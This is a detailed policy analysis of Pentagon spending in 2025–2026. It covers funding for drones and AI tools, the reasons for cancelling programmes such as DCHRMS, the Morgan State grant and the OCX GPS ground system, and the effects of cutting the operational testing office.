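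The prospects for the other $50 billion were poor by December. The House had planned a reconciliation bill with only $60 billion for defence. If Congress had divided that sum in the same proportions as the Pentagon's $350 billion request, the group would have received about $9 billion. But Forecast International expected the money to go mainly to needs arising from the war with Iran, especially replacement munitions.

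In November Democrats won majorities in both chambers, Forecast International reported. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, thought a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option and reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate defence spending subcommittee, also expected a total nearer $1 trillion and said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. The annual request alone was $1.15 trillion, so even the additions in the Senate draft could still be cut.

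The current stopgap was due to expire on 11 December. On 8 December House appropriators released another, which would run to 19 March 2027. The measure would also fund military construction, veterans' programmes and Congress for the full year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). The rest of the Pentagon would stay on stopgap funding. Senate leaders were preparing a broader bill, and it was unclear how the chambers would agree, according to Marcia Smith's *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (2026).

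At its 2026 funding rate, the group could expect about $105 million between 1 October and 19 March, unless Congress made an exception. It might receive less if any of its 2026 money came from reconciliation. Rosenberg reported in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) that the White House had asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes, including some counter-drone ones, and had said it would send more requests. The House did not include the $5 billion the White House wanted for Golden Dome.

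### How quickly the Pentagon spends one-time money

The Senate committee also objects that the Pentagon commits one-time money more slowly than ordinary appropriations, noting that half of the 2025 reconciliation money was still uncommitted after almost a year. CSIS reports that Democratic senators asked in the summer why the Pentagon needed more money when it still had so much left.

The 50 percent figure is less damaging than it sounds, because the Pentagon has a little over four years to use the money and had committed half of it in about a quarter of that time. The committee gives no comparable percentage for ordinary funds. Money also counts as uncommitted whether a manager is sensibly waiting for a better drone or can't get a contract written.

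It does weaken the claim that one-time money gets weapons to troops faster. Hurst valued the freedom to commit money later, while Whitney stressed that drones change within weeks. The Pentagon could meet both concerns by buying some drones at once and keeping the rest of the money in reserve, but Congress would need to know how much was set aside for each. To match the pace of the 2025 law, the group would have had to commit about $27 billion in its first year, more than 100 times its 2026 budget.

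### The Iran war and the accounts that pay for command software

Software for military headquarters has a different funding problem, because it usually shares an annual operating account with fuel, repairs and training. Nobody had budgeted for the war with Iran when it began on 28 February 2026. Hurst told Congress in May that operations had cost $29 billion so far, which the Pentagon acknowledged was incomplete. By 21 July Hegseth put the cost at $37.5 billion.

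Suppose, for example, that a headquarters has $100 million for the year and plans to spend $60 million on fuel, $38 million on training and repairs, and $2 million on an AI planning tool. The war raises the fuel bill to $70 million, so the commander has to save $10 million. She can't fly aircraft without fuel, and if she postpones repairs, she may lose aircraft she needs. If the tool's subscription is due for renewal, she can save $2 million by letting it lapse.

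Lackey, whose company sells planning tools, argues that the war threatened to do this across the military. Shortages that usually appear in September, the last month of the fiscal year, arrived months early. He adds that the commands that most need to decide quickly are often the least able to pay for tools that help them do so.

The evidence that this hurt software is indirect, because the Navy cuts he cites were to training and flying. A commander at war might also keep her planning software and cancel an exercise instead, since the software helps her run the war.

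In June the White House asked Congress for an $87.6 billion supplemental, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. About $17.3 billion of this was for operating costs and $21 billion was for munitions. Lackey found no dedicated money for the AI software that Trump had told agencies to adopt that month. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without details. He wants Congress to add a separate line for AI software. The $17.3 billion would also ease the competition for operating money, as would the $1.7 billion that Senate appropriators later proposed for an expected fuel shortage in fiscal 2027, but commanders could still spend the money on something other than AI software.

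The planning tool complicates the appropriators' case. It is in the yearly budget but can still lose its money mid-year, because Congress funds the account as a whole and the commander decides how to divide it. A separate budget line would protect the tool, but it would also make it harder for the commander to drop the tool if it proved useless.

### Which weapons would make way for drones

Emil Michael suggested another way to protect the drone money. In June 2026 he said at the Hudson Institute that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would weigh how many of its "exquisite weapons and systems" to give up to keep funding cheap autonomous ones. Kristen Smith (2026) relays his remarks from Breaking Defense in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*.

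He could not have replaced the whole $53.6 billion this way. Cancelling all $6.9 billion for F-35 fighters in the House bill would cover about an eighth of the gap. To cover the rest, the Pentagon would have to give up most of the 21 ships in the same bill. A transfer of $5 billion or $10 billion is easier to imagine and would still give the group more than either appropriations committee proposed.

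Congress would have to agree, and its members often defend older weapons. When the Pentagon cut its request for Army aircraft, including Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, the House Armed Services Committee proposed 27 percent more than the request and House appropriators proposed 47 percent more. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed 7 percent less than the request. The Pentagon then said it was willing to reconsider the reductions, according to Forecast International.

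Michael's proposal is still close to what the Senate appropriators want, because it makes the Pentagon choose between drones and other spending. Hegseth could have given Congress that choice in April, for example by requesting $10 billion for the group in the base budget and $9 billion less for older aircraft and ships. Members who wanted both would then have had to find more money or vote against one.

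## Are projects cut for failing or for not fitting the priorities?

A weapon can lose its funding even if it hasn't failed. When the Army cancelled its Ground Combat Vehicle, its acquisitions chief, Heidi Shyu, said the service had "sacrificed" it to save other programmes and that performance had nothing to do with the decision, according to CSBA, a Washington think tank. Most people assume the Pentagon usually cancels projects because their costs run out of control.

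In *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process*, McNicol, Burns and Wu (2015) tested that assumption for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. They studied 278 major programmes that entered full development between 1970 and 2007, of which the government cancelled 53. They could estimate cost growth for 176 programmes. The cost per unit had grown by at least half in 50 of these. The government cancelled ten of those 50, or 20 percent, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Programmes with big overruns were therefore somewhat more likely to be cancelled, but most survived.

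The earlier study's main weakness is that it had no cost estimates for 28 of the 53 cancelled programmes. Even if all 28 had large overruns, the government would have cancelled 38 of the 78 programmes with such overruns and kept about half. In *Acquisition Policy, Cost Growth, and Cancellations of Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, McNicol (2018) repeated the analysis with 311 programmes. Forty percent of the cancelled programmes he could measure had large overruns, compared with 28 percent of the completed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

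Timing predicts cancellations better, since about 60 percent of them fell in two periods of deep budget cuts. The government cancelled 13 programmes from 1990 to 1993, when funding was falling sharply, and only three in the next seven years. Some of those 13 cancellations probably had another cause, because the end of the Cold War removed the need for several nuclear weapons then in development.

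Neither study measured whether the weapons worked. McNicol could not collect performance data for many programmes, so cost growth has to serve as a rough measure of failure. A shortage of money explains recent cuts less well than earlier ones, because Hegseth made his cuts in 2025, when Congress gave the Pentagon extra money through reconciliation.

### The personnel system that was six years late

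On 20 March 2025 Hegseth ended the Defense Civilian Human Resources Management System (DCHRMS). Its managers wanted to merge six databases into one cloud system and replace the Pentagon's ageing software for civilian staff. *DCHRMS Deployment Decision Criteria* (2021), from DCPAS, the Pentagon agency that advises on civilian personnel, put the number of employees the system would eventually cover at over 900,000.

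The project began in 2018 as a one-year job costing $36 million. By 2025 it was $280 million over budget, about 7.8 times the original cost, which is where Hegseth's "780%" comes from. Defense One's *DOD cuts $580M in programs, contracts, and grants* (2025) reports that the project had cost more than $300 million and was still not operational. The Department of Defense's *DOD to Cut $580 Million in Spending* (2025) puts the delay at nearly eight years, while Perez, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, puts it at six. Six must be right, because a one-year project that began in 2018 could not have been eight years late by March 2025.

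DCHRMS clearly failed to meet its plan, but the plan may have been unachievable. For weapons that entered development between 1987 and 2002, McNicol attributes about 21 percentage points of the average 37 percent cost growth to unrealistic starting assumptions, and at most about 4 points to later management lapses and outside events. Personnel software may behave differently, but one year and $36 million was very little for a system that had to apply the many laws on Pentagon employment to 900,000 people. Part of the 780 percent overrun is therefore probably due to a poor first estimate.

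Hegseth can't recover money already spent on an over-budget project, so he should decide whether to cancel it by comparing the cost of finishing with the cost of the best alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing DCHRMS would cost $100 million. He should finish it if an equally good replacement would cost $150 million, even though it is 780 percent over budget, and cancel it if the replacement would cost $40 million. Perez reports that the system needed at least two more years of development and testing, and that Hegseth thought further investment would throw "good taxpayer money after bad". He may well have been right, but the public figures include only what the Pentagon had spent, not what finishing would have cost.

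Hegseth called the project "an important mission we still need to achieve" and asked for a new plan within 60 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOD cuts $580M in programs, contracts and grants* (2025). It is unclear what became of that plan. In December 2025 the White House budget office and the federal personnel agency told government departments to pause their own personnel systems and prepare to join a single one by fiscal 2028. The memorandum *Creating “Federal HR 2.0” by Consolidating Core Human Capital Management* (Vought and Kupor, 2025) leaves out military personnel and intelligence agencies at first but doesn't mention the Pentagon's civilians by name.

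Oracle won the contract for the new system in June 2026. The contract runs for ten years and is worth nearly $400 million, according to FedScoop's *Oracle wins OPM contract*. OPM, the personnel agency, expects the system to serve about two million civilian employees. DCHRMS was itself a version of Oracle's cloud personnel product, which the Pentagon had been configuring since autumn 2018 (DCPAS, 2021). If the Pentagon's civilians join the new system, they will get software from the same supplier, seven or more years later. This suggests that DCHRMS's problems came less from the product than from fitting it to the Pentagon's rules, and the new system will have to fit many of the same rules.

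### Why $580 million in cancellations freed about $170 million

In the same memo, Hegseth cancelled $360 million in research grants and $30 million in consulting contracts. The whole package came to just over $580 million, which leaves about $190 million for DCHRMS and anything else. (Nextgov/FCW describes the software as almost half of the cuts. That would be about $280 million, the same as the overrun, and the parts would then add up to about $670 million.)

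Hegseth expected to have only about $170 million, or 29 percent of the total, to spend on other things. No official breakdown of the difference appears to be public, but one of the grants he announced he was ending, $9 million for "equitable" machine learning, shows how such a gap can arise. HigherGov's *Project Grant N000142212716*, a record of the award, shows that the government's commitment fell from $9,000,000 to $7,353,982. The grant had started in 2022, and the university kept what the Pentagon had already committed for the first three years, so the cancellation freed about $1.65 million, or 18 percent of the announced figure.

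Ending a contract also costs money. The government can terminate any contract "for convenience", but it must reimburse the company's wind-down costs, as a procurement lawyer points out in McCarter & English's *How the Unraveling of Two Pentagon Projects May Result in a Costly* (2025). If the Pentagon then buys a replacement, it saves even less. The total value of announced cancellations therefore overstates the money left for drones or anything else. In April, Hegseth gave such a "running total" of nearly $6 billion, quoted in Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth Announces Additional $5.1 Billion in DOD Spending Cuts* (2025).

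### The grant for "equitable" machine learning

Hegseth listed the machine learning grant among spending "inconsistent with the priorities" of the Pentagon, along with grants on diversity, climate change, social science and the Covid-19 response. He said, "I need lethal machine learning models, not equitable machine learning models." He did not accuse the researchers of being late or doing poor work.

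The recipient was Morgan State University, a historically Black university in Maryland. Hegseth left out the end of the project's title, "Cybersecurity Implications for National Defense". According to the Department of Defense's award notice, the military services' research offices evaluated 14 proposals from a pool of 36 eligible universities. When it won the grant, the university said in *Naval Research Awards Morgan Grant* that the work would meet a "critical" defence need for research on AI and cybersecurity, and that its centres would study the development of formal standards. This announcement is a technical case for the grant, though it was not written in reply to Hegseth.

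Researchers on fairness study why a model makes more mistakes about some groups of people than others, often because its training data contained too few examples of them. A model that learned to spot vehicles from desert footage and fails in mud has the same kind of fault. Methods for finding uneven errors are therefore useful to someone who wants a lethal model, because a weapon that is 95 percent accurate overall may be only 70 percent accurate in one town.

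Hegseth's defenders can reasonably reply that the Pentagon should pay for that research under a military heading and judge it by military results. The grant was partly meant to build up the university's research and recruit students into science, so some of the money would have had only a distant effect on weapons. But that argument applies equally to grants the Pentagon has made since. In September 2026 it awarded $9.9 million to Prairie View A&M University (2026), another historically Black university, for a centre on machine learning for "advanced national defense" that will also build research capacity and train a workforce. Crockett (2026) reports in *Inaugural $10M DoW Grant to Enhance University, Defense Research Capacity* that North Carolina A&T won $10 million the same month for work on AI, autonomy, cyber resilience and quantum systems.

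The sums, the subject and the kind of university are all close to those of the cancelled Morgan State grant, and the clearest difference is the stated purpose. This is fairly good evidence that Hegseth cut the grant because it did not fit politically, as he said. There is no sign that anyone assessed its results first.

### Contracts cut as duplicates

On 10 April 2025 Hegseth ended a much larger set of contracts for a third reason, duplication. *Continuing Elimination of Wasteful Spending at the DoD* (Hegseth, 2025) lists four IT services contracts. Under one, Accenture resold other companies' cloud services to the Air Force, which could buy them directly. Another was for a help desk at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that repeated work another defence agency already did. Hegseth put the value of the terminated contracts, including 11 others for consulting on diversity, climate, Covid-19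 and "non-essential activities", at $5.1 billion and the savings at nearly $4 billion.

That is 78 percent, far more than the 29 percent in March, perhaps because more of the money lay in future years. The estimate is loose, though. In a video, Hegseth put the savings from the four IT contracts at $1.8 billion, $1.4 billion, $500 million and $500 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues new directive to rein in Pentagon spending on IT* (2025). These add up to $4.2 billion, more than the memo's total for all 15.

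It makes obvious sense to stop paying a reseller for something the Air Force can buy itself. The case for cutting the consulting work is weaker. Hegseth said the Pentagon's own civilians could do it more efficiently "using existing resources", but he offered no comparison of cost or quality, and DefenseScoop noted that he was making major cuts to the civilian workforce at the time. If the remaining staff couldn't take on the work, the Pentagon would have to hire people, pay another contractor or do without. Hiring people or paying another contractor would reduce the savings.

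Removing duplicates can also give one company more of the business. The Army abruptly dropped plans for a $10 billion software development competition in 2025. Four months later it combined 75 Palantir contracts and subcontracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). A single agreement can bring a discount. The Department of War's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026) projects that a similar deal, lasting up to ten years, will save at least $441 million, or roughly 6 percent of its value.

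The hardest case to justify on any of these grounds is that of two personnel systems, one for the Navy and one for the Air Force. In August 2025 Alper reported for Reuters that the services were poised to cancel both projects, which were nearly complete and together worth over $800 million. Some officials reportedly wanted to steer new projects to companies such as Salesforce and Palantir. The Air Force's system was on track in April but on hold by the end of May, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cancels Decade-Long Software Upgrades, Eyes Salesforce and Palantir* (2025).

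HR Grapevine's *‘Beyond exasperated’* (2025) reports that the Pentagon said it wanted money "spent wisely". A newer commercial product could justify starting again if it were much cheaper to run. But finishing a nearly complete project usually costs little, so the replacement has to be much better. The Pentagon published no comparison, and Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, told Reuters that without one the decision "reeks of corruption". The public record doesn't establish corruption, but it does show that the Pentagon stopped two projects near completion after letting DCHRMS run six years late.

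The Army continued with its personnel system, IPPS-A, despite repeated delays and more than $900 million in costs, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Human Capital Management Systems Become More Self-Serve*. IPPS-A grew out of an earlier system that the Pentagon never deployed.

### Advana becomes the War Data Platform

Pentagon leaders kept Advana, a popular analytics platform, although its tools may not have served the wider department. They renamed it the War Data Platform and gave it the high-priority job of helping the Pentagon pass a financial audit.

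The Pentagon has failed eight times to win a clean opinion on its accounts and wants one for fiscal 2028. Its budget chief, Jules Hurst, decided he could not modernise all of its financial systems in two years. Instead, staff copy data from 70 critical systems into the War Data Platform and check it there with commercial software, including Palantir's (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*). About 56 percent of the Pentagon's assets now have clean opinions, the first time a majority has had them, although Vincent doesn't separate the platform's contribution from that of other changes.

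No saving was announced. Instead, the government gave Accenture's federal business a five-year order worth over $821 million to connect the platform's parts, 15 months after Hegseth ended other Accenture work as non-essential. The jobs differ, so the two decisions are compatible, and they show that a cut to one contract is weak evidence of whether the government wants to keep using the supplier.

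Advana had real problems, and a stricter manager might have ended it. It probably survived because the Pentagon already depended on it and Hurst needed it to meet a deadline.

### OCX, thirteen years of GPS software

OCX was a new ground-control system for GPS satellites, made largely of software. The defence company RTX was developing it for the Space Force until the Pentagon's acquisition chief cancelled it on 17 April 2026. According to the Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System* (2026), OCX could not deliver what GPS needed soon enough or at an acceptable risk.

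The evidence is better for OCX than for any of the other cases. The Space Force accepted the system from its contractor in July 2025, after years of factory tests. Engineers then connected it to the satellites, ground stations and receivers it had to work with, and found problems "across a broad range of capability areas" that would have endangered existing military and civilian GPS services. Col. Stephen Hobbs, who commands the unit that operates GPS, said his team compared the remaining work with what the current system could do and concluded that investing more in OCX was no longer the best option. The public case against DCHRMS doesn't include such a comparison.

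The Space Force could cancel the OCX GPS ground control system because it had an alternative. During OCX's delays, it had spent ten years improving the old control system, which Lockheed Martin manages, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026). The upgrades already let troops use the newer satellites' encrypted signals, but GAO warns in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) that satellites now in orbit cannot fully use some of their most advanced features without OCX.

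The Space Force puts the cost of OCX, the cancelled GPS ground system, at about $6.27 billion as of January 2026, while GAO puts it at more than $7 billion over 13 years. The Space Force announced no figure for savings from the cancellation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Cancels $6B GPS Ground System Contract*, RTX remained under contract for a follow-on version, so the cancellation did not immediately end all spending on OCX.

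Poor performance ended OCX, but only after more than a decade. GAO calls this pattern "fail slow" and blames incentives to sign large contracts early and spend the money before another programme gets it. Ending OCX also suited current priorities. Tom Ainsworth, the acting acquisition chief who recommended the decision, used the announcement to argue for small, rapid deliveries over "all or nothing" systems. Hegseth's preference for speed may have made it easier to admit a failure that was already apparent.

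### Comparing the cases

| Case | Stated reason | Public evidence for it | Money freed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCHRMS | Late and over budget | Strong on delay and overrun; no figure for the cost of finishing | Not given separately | A new plan, then a government-wide Oracle system that may include Pentagon civilians |
| Morgan State grant | Inconsistent with priorities | Its subject; nothing on the quality of its work | About $1.65 million of $9 million | AI grants of similar size for other universities |
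| IT services contracts | Duplication | Plausible for cloud resale; thin for consulting | Nearly $4 billion claimed for all the April cuts | Work due to move to Pentagon staff |
| Navy and Air Force personnel software | Spending money wisely | Weak, since both projects were nearly complete | None stated | A possible new competition |
| Advana (reshaped) | Tools may not have served the whole department | An official's account | None stated | The War Data Platform, with an $821 million integration order |
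| OCX | Too late and too risky | Strong, from integrated tests | None stated | Upgrades to the old control system |

These cases can disprove a simple rule, but they can't show how often failing projects get cut. They are here because they made news, and five of the six rows describe something the Pentagon stopped or moved to stop. Suppose 20 of the Pentagon's 100 projects are failing, and it cancels four of those and four sound ones. It has left 16 of the 20 failing projects running, but someone who looks only at the eight cancellations will find that half were failing and might conclude that the Pentagon judges projects by results about half the time. McNicol's studies are more useful on this point because they include the programmes that survived.

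The cases show that poor performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to be cut. Hegseth cut the Morgan State grant without alleging poor performance, and the Army kept IPPS-A despite years of it.

The two kinds of cut also differ in whether the Pentagon still wanted the work done. When it ended DCHRMS and OCX for poor results, it still wanted a personnel system and a way to control GPS satellites. GAO describes a similar case, the Army's augmented-reality headset, which cost an estimated $1.8 billion. Nearly 10,000 units are going into storage because they don't meet soldiers' needs, and the Army is starting a new programme to develop a replacement. Replicator also missed its target, but funding for its mission increased. In the case of the Morgan State grant, the Pentagon kept paying universities for AI research but dropped the goal of fairness, which Hegseth objected to.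 A company whose product fails may therefore lose its contract to a competitor, while researchers whose subject falls out of favour may find no buyer in the Pentagon, even if their work is excellent.

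## Does less independent testing deliver weapons faster, and at what risk?

Hegseth and his critics disagree about the effects of less independent testing, as well as about how to weigh speed against proof. Hegseth expects weapons to arrive sooner if fewer officials in Washington check the tests, while his critics expect more faulty weapons to reach troops. In May 2025 he cut the Pentagon's testing office to a fraction of its size. So far, the evidence from the 18 months since then shows much more about what the office can no longer do than about whether weapons arrive sooner or have more faults.

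### The order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" at the office, which made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. He told the office to drop those functions and keep 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones. Only one civilian could belong to the Senior Executive Service, the government's top rank of career managers. Civilians who lost their posts were to get layoff notices within seven days. Hegseth put the office's existing senior executives on leave and appointed Carroll Quade, who oversaw testing for the Navy, to run it.

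Contracting officers had the same seven days to end all contractor support. After 60 days, the office could ask for some of it back, subject to review by the deputy secretary. The contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses, which analyses test results for the office. Its president, Norton Schwartz, told staff that the Pentagon had ended all the institute's work for the office and that the institute could not keep all its current staff, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

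Hegseth said all this would save more than $300 million a year. CBS News put the office's annual cost at roughly $377 million, so he was proposing to cut about four-fifths of it. Salaries can explain only a small part of the saving. Even if each of the 96 civilian posts he eliminated cost $250,000 a year, a generous guess, they would total $24 million. The rest would have to come from contracts and from other programmes the office manages, such as one that develops ways to protect aircraft in combat. Hegseth published no breakdown, and there is no public record of how much the Pentagon has saved.

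He explained the trade-off more openly in a speech that November, quoted by Military Times (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater chance of buying bad weapons so that troops would spend less time fighting with old ones. GAO accepts his point about operational risk. In a passage quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster*, it warned that every month of delay leaves troops relying on ageing, less capable equipment.

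### Why the staff figures disagree

Published accounts put the office's original size anywhere from 94 to 126, mainly because they count different things.

| Starting figure | What it counts | Size after the order | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Personnel, 82 of them civilians | 45, including 15 military | 52 percent |
| 106 | Filled civilian posts | 30 | 72 percent |
| 118 | Civilian employees | 30 | 75 percent |
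| 126 | Authorised civilian posts, filled or vacant | 30 | 76 percent |

The lowest figure comes from Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. CBS News reported 118. GAO gave the highest, 126 posts, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* adds that 106 of them were filled at the time.

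The press count of 82 civilians is still lower than 106. GAO includes administrative staff, which may explain some of the difference, and the counts may come from different dates. GAO's breakdown by unit lists only 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October 2025, and then a stopgap spending law paused such layoffs across the government. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised civilian posts, a little over a third of the original number. (The 45 people in Hegseth's order, by contrast, were not all civilians.) Teams recovered unevenly. The cyber team fell from ten posts to five and then returned to nine, but the land warfare team fell from 19 to four and had regained only one post.

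### GAO's audit of June 2026

GAO examined the reorganisation between January and June 2026 at the request of a Senate committee. The auditors analysed the office's staffing records, read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses and interviewed officials, including "action officers", the people who assess individual weapons. The audit is good evidence about the office's capacity but much weaker evidence about the quality of the weapons troops receive, because the auditors did not compare weapons the office had reviewed with weapons it hadn't.

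The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some of the 92 programmes had finished their tests, and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The office decided that still others no longer needed oversight. Without a count for each reason, outsiders can't tell how many of the 92 still needed it.

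The remaining staff had more work even though the list was shorter. There were about two programmes for every authorised civilian post before the order, almost six just after it, and nearly four by January 2026. Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, work outside their expertise, or both. Military Times reports a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that many drones have to withstand.

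Ending the contracts also caused some immediate problems that did not help field weapons any sooner. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the Pentagon's raw test data, and action officers lost access to it for about two months. They also had less secure office space, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. The office created a technical director's post and a new team for space and strategic warfare, and a smaller headquarters may well need fewer internal approvals. The office also says it is rewriting its policies so that evaluators can use data from contractors' trials, engineering tests and early use by troops. This could save time by avoiding repeated tests, much as GAO recommended in its December 2025 report on testing. But judging whether a contractor's trial was realistic takes expertise, and the office has fewer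 experts.

The audit's most worrying finding for AI is that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects (about 14 percent) on the middle tier of acquisition, the five-year route for prototypes and quick fielding. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to cover more of these projects. Some action officers feared that the military services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, but GAO did not report that any service had done so. The count is from a single date, so it does not show how much of the shortfall Hegseth caused.

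### A rifle that left the list, and the uncounted AI systems

In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, POGO counted only programmes marked for operational testing, whose number fell from 251 in May 2025 to 152 that August. GAO's 173 also includes programmes that the office oversees for live-fire testing alone, which probably explains most of the difference.

The Army's new XM7 rifle, which has a computerised sight, was one of the programmes that lost operational oversight. The testing office had previously found that the rifle and sight together were unlikely to complete a 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The office kept the XM7 under live-fire oversight, and the Army can still run operational trials itself. But the rifle was a poor candidate for less scrutiny, especially from an office that Congress created partly because of problems with the M16.

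There appears to be no public count of AI or autonomous systems among the programmes that left the list. GAO sorts its staffing figures by type of warfare, and a programme's name often doesn't show whether it uses AI. The office still covers some uncrewed systems, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has entries on the Navy's MQ-25 carrier drone and on small Army drones launched from aircraft. But one of the two abolished directorates handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times.

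For stand-alone AI tools, the removals may matter less than the rules for getting on the oversight list. The office adds a programme if it is expensive enough, attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides an important new fighting capability. A cheap targeting tool on the software pathway could qualify on either of the last two grounds, but someone has to choose to add it, and a director whose staff can't keep up with 173 programmes has good reason not to. At a hearing in July 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the office, whether she would keep adding programmes at Congress's request. Henninger did not commit to doing so, according to POGO.

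### Fielding times since the cut

No published figure shows that weapons have arrived sooner because of the reorganisation. The most relevant measure has worsened. In its 2026 annual assessment, GAO found that the average time for major programmes to deliver a capability had increased to over 12 years. This is weak evidence against the reorganisation, because most of those programmes began long before Hegseth took office. GAO blames overly optimistic schedules and immature technology, and a smaller testing office could not have fixed either within a year.

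Older evidence is more useful because it shows how much delay the office caused when fully staffed. For *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), GAO asked the military services which programmes had had significant disputes with the office over operational tests. The services named 42 of the 454 programmes it oversaw between fiscal 2010 and 2014, or 9 percent. They had good reason to remember such disputes, so the true share is unlikely to be much higher. GAO concluded that the effects on cost and schedule were limited.

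If each of those 42 disputes delayed its programme by six months, the average delay across all 454 programmes would be about 17 days. Removing the office entirely would then save an average of 17 days from a process that takes more than 12 years. The estimate leaves out routine paperwork, which programme managers also complain about, but the paperwork would have to be very slow to change the result much.

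An earlier DOT&E analysis supports this. It found that delays grew longer when tests revealed performance problems, but found no statistical evidence that difficulties in conducting the tests lengthened delays. The longest delays followed problems that first appeared in operational tests, after engineers had settled the design. DOT&E was defending its own work, but the finding is consistent with GAO's separate evidence on late testing. If the finding is right, skipping a test saves time mainly because the problems it would have revealed go unfixed.

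The office also rarely rejects a plan outright. In fiscal 2025 it approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, and rejected one of each because the programmes lacked the resources to check the simulations they wanted to rely on. It often attached conditions to its approvals, which can take time to meet.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for AI tools that change every month, because a six-month dispute that is trivial for a submarine could outlast an AI model. The best test of Hegseth's view would be to compare how long similar small projects took to reach troops with and without the office's oversight. The office probably dropped the easier cases, so researchers would have to adjust for that. The Pentagon has the records for this comparison but doesn't seem to have published one.

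### Harm so far, and harm that testers might miss

Military Times notes that GAO found a greater risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case in which the cuts let a weapon with such a fault reach troops. No such case appears to have come to light since. The demonstrated harm is to the office, which lost expertise, went without its central test data for two months and missed a deadline set by Congress.

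The lack of a confirmed failure is only slightly reassuring. Many weapons that lost oversight in 2025 won't reach troops in large numbers for years. If one does fail, investigators would have to show that the office would have caught the fault before they could link the failure to the lost oversight, which is hard when the test never took place.

The annual report for fiscal 2025 gives an early indication, although the year ended only four months after Hegseth's order. The office judges whether a system is effective (able to complete its missions), suitable (reliable, safe and usable enough for troops to depend on) and survivable.

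| Judgement | Passed in fiscal 2025 | Passed in the previous nine years | Average judged per year in those nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36 percent) | 89 of 167 (53 percent) | 19 |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23 percent) | 77 of 159 (48 percent) | 18 |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50 percent) | 40 of 132 (30 percent) | 15 |

The pass rates do not show that weapons got worse because Hegseth cut the office. If the true rate for effectiveness were still 53 percent, a result as bad as 4 in 11 would occur by chance about one year in five. The suitability result would be less likely to occur by chance, at about 6 percent, but engineers designed these systems long before the reorganisation. Survivability improved while the other two rates fell.

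The Pentagon's testing office judged the effectiveness of 11 systems, down from an average of 19 a year. In ten of its 28 evaluations, it could not make one or more of the three judgements because early fielding and early trials had not produced enough data. It also said some test programmes were inadequate, partly for lack of operational testing before early fielding. The push for speed therefore already meant that the Pentagon knew less about some weapons when troops received them. The reorganisation probably explains little of this because it came so late in the year, but the office now has fewer people to obtain the missing data.

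Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, argues in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that cutting the office will cost more than it saves. The claim is plausible but unproven. The cancelled GPS ground system, OCX, cost about $6.27 billion, roughly 21 times the $300 million a year that Hegseth expects to save. But operational tests come late, after the Pentagon has spent most of the development money. If the office's warnings saved only a tenth of the cost of such a project, the office would need to help stop one about every two years to justify its funding on financial grounds. This calculation leaves out the lives of the people who use the weapons, and protecting them is the main reason the office exists.

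### Can the military services test their own weapons?

The best defence of the cuts is that the Army, Navy and Air Force run most tests and write the first evaluations, while the testing office reviews their plans and gives a second opinion. A former senior defence official told Defense One that equipment was unlikely to become less safe because the services do so much testing themselves. The official thought lowering test standards would be a more serious concern, but Hegseth's order did not lower them.

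This is a good answer to the claim that nobody now tests weapons, but it is less persuasive when a service badly wants a weapon, as the Army wanted the Sergeant York gun despite the testing office's verdict. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers ultimately answer to their own service, whose leaders have incentives to field weapons quickly.

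Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could carry out its legal duties. His service under Trump makes his criticism hard to dismiss as partisan, though he was defending an office he once led.

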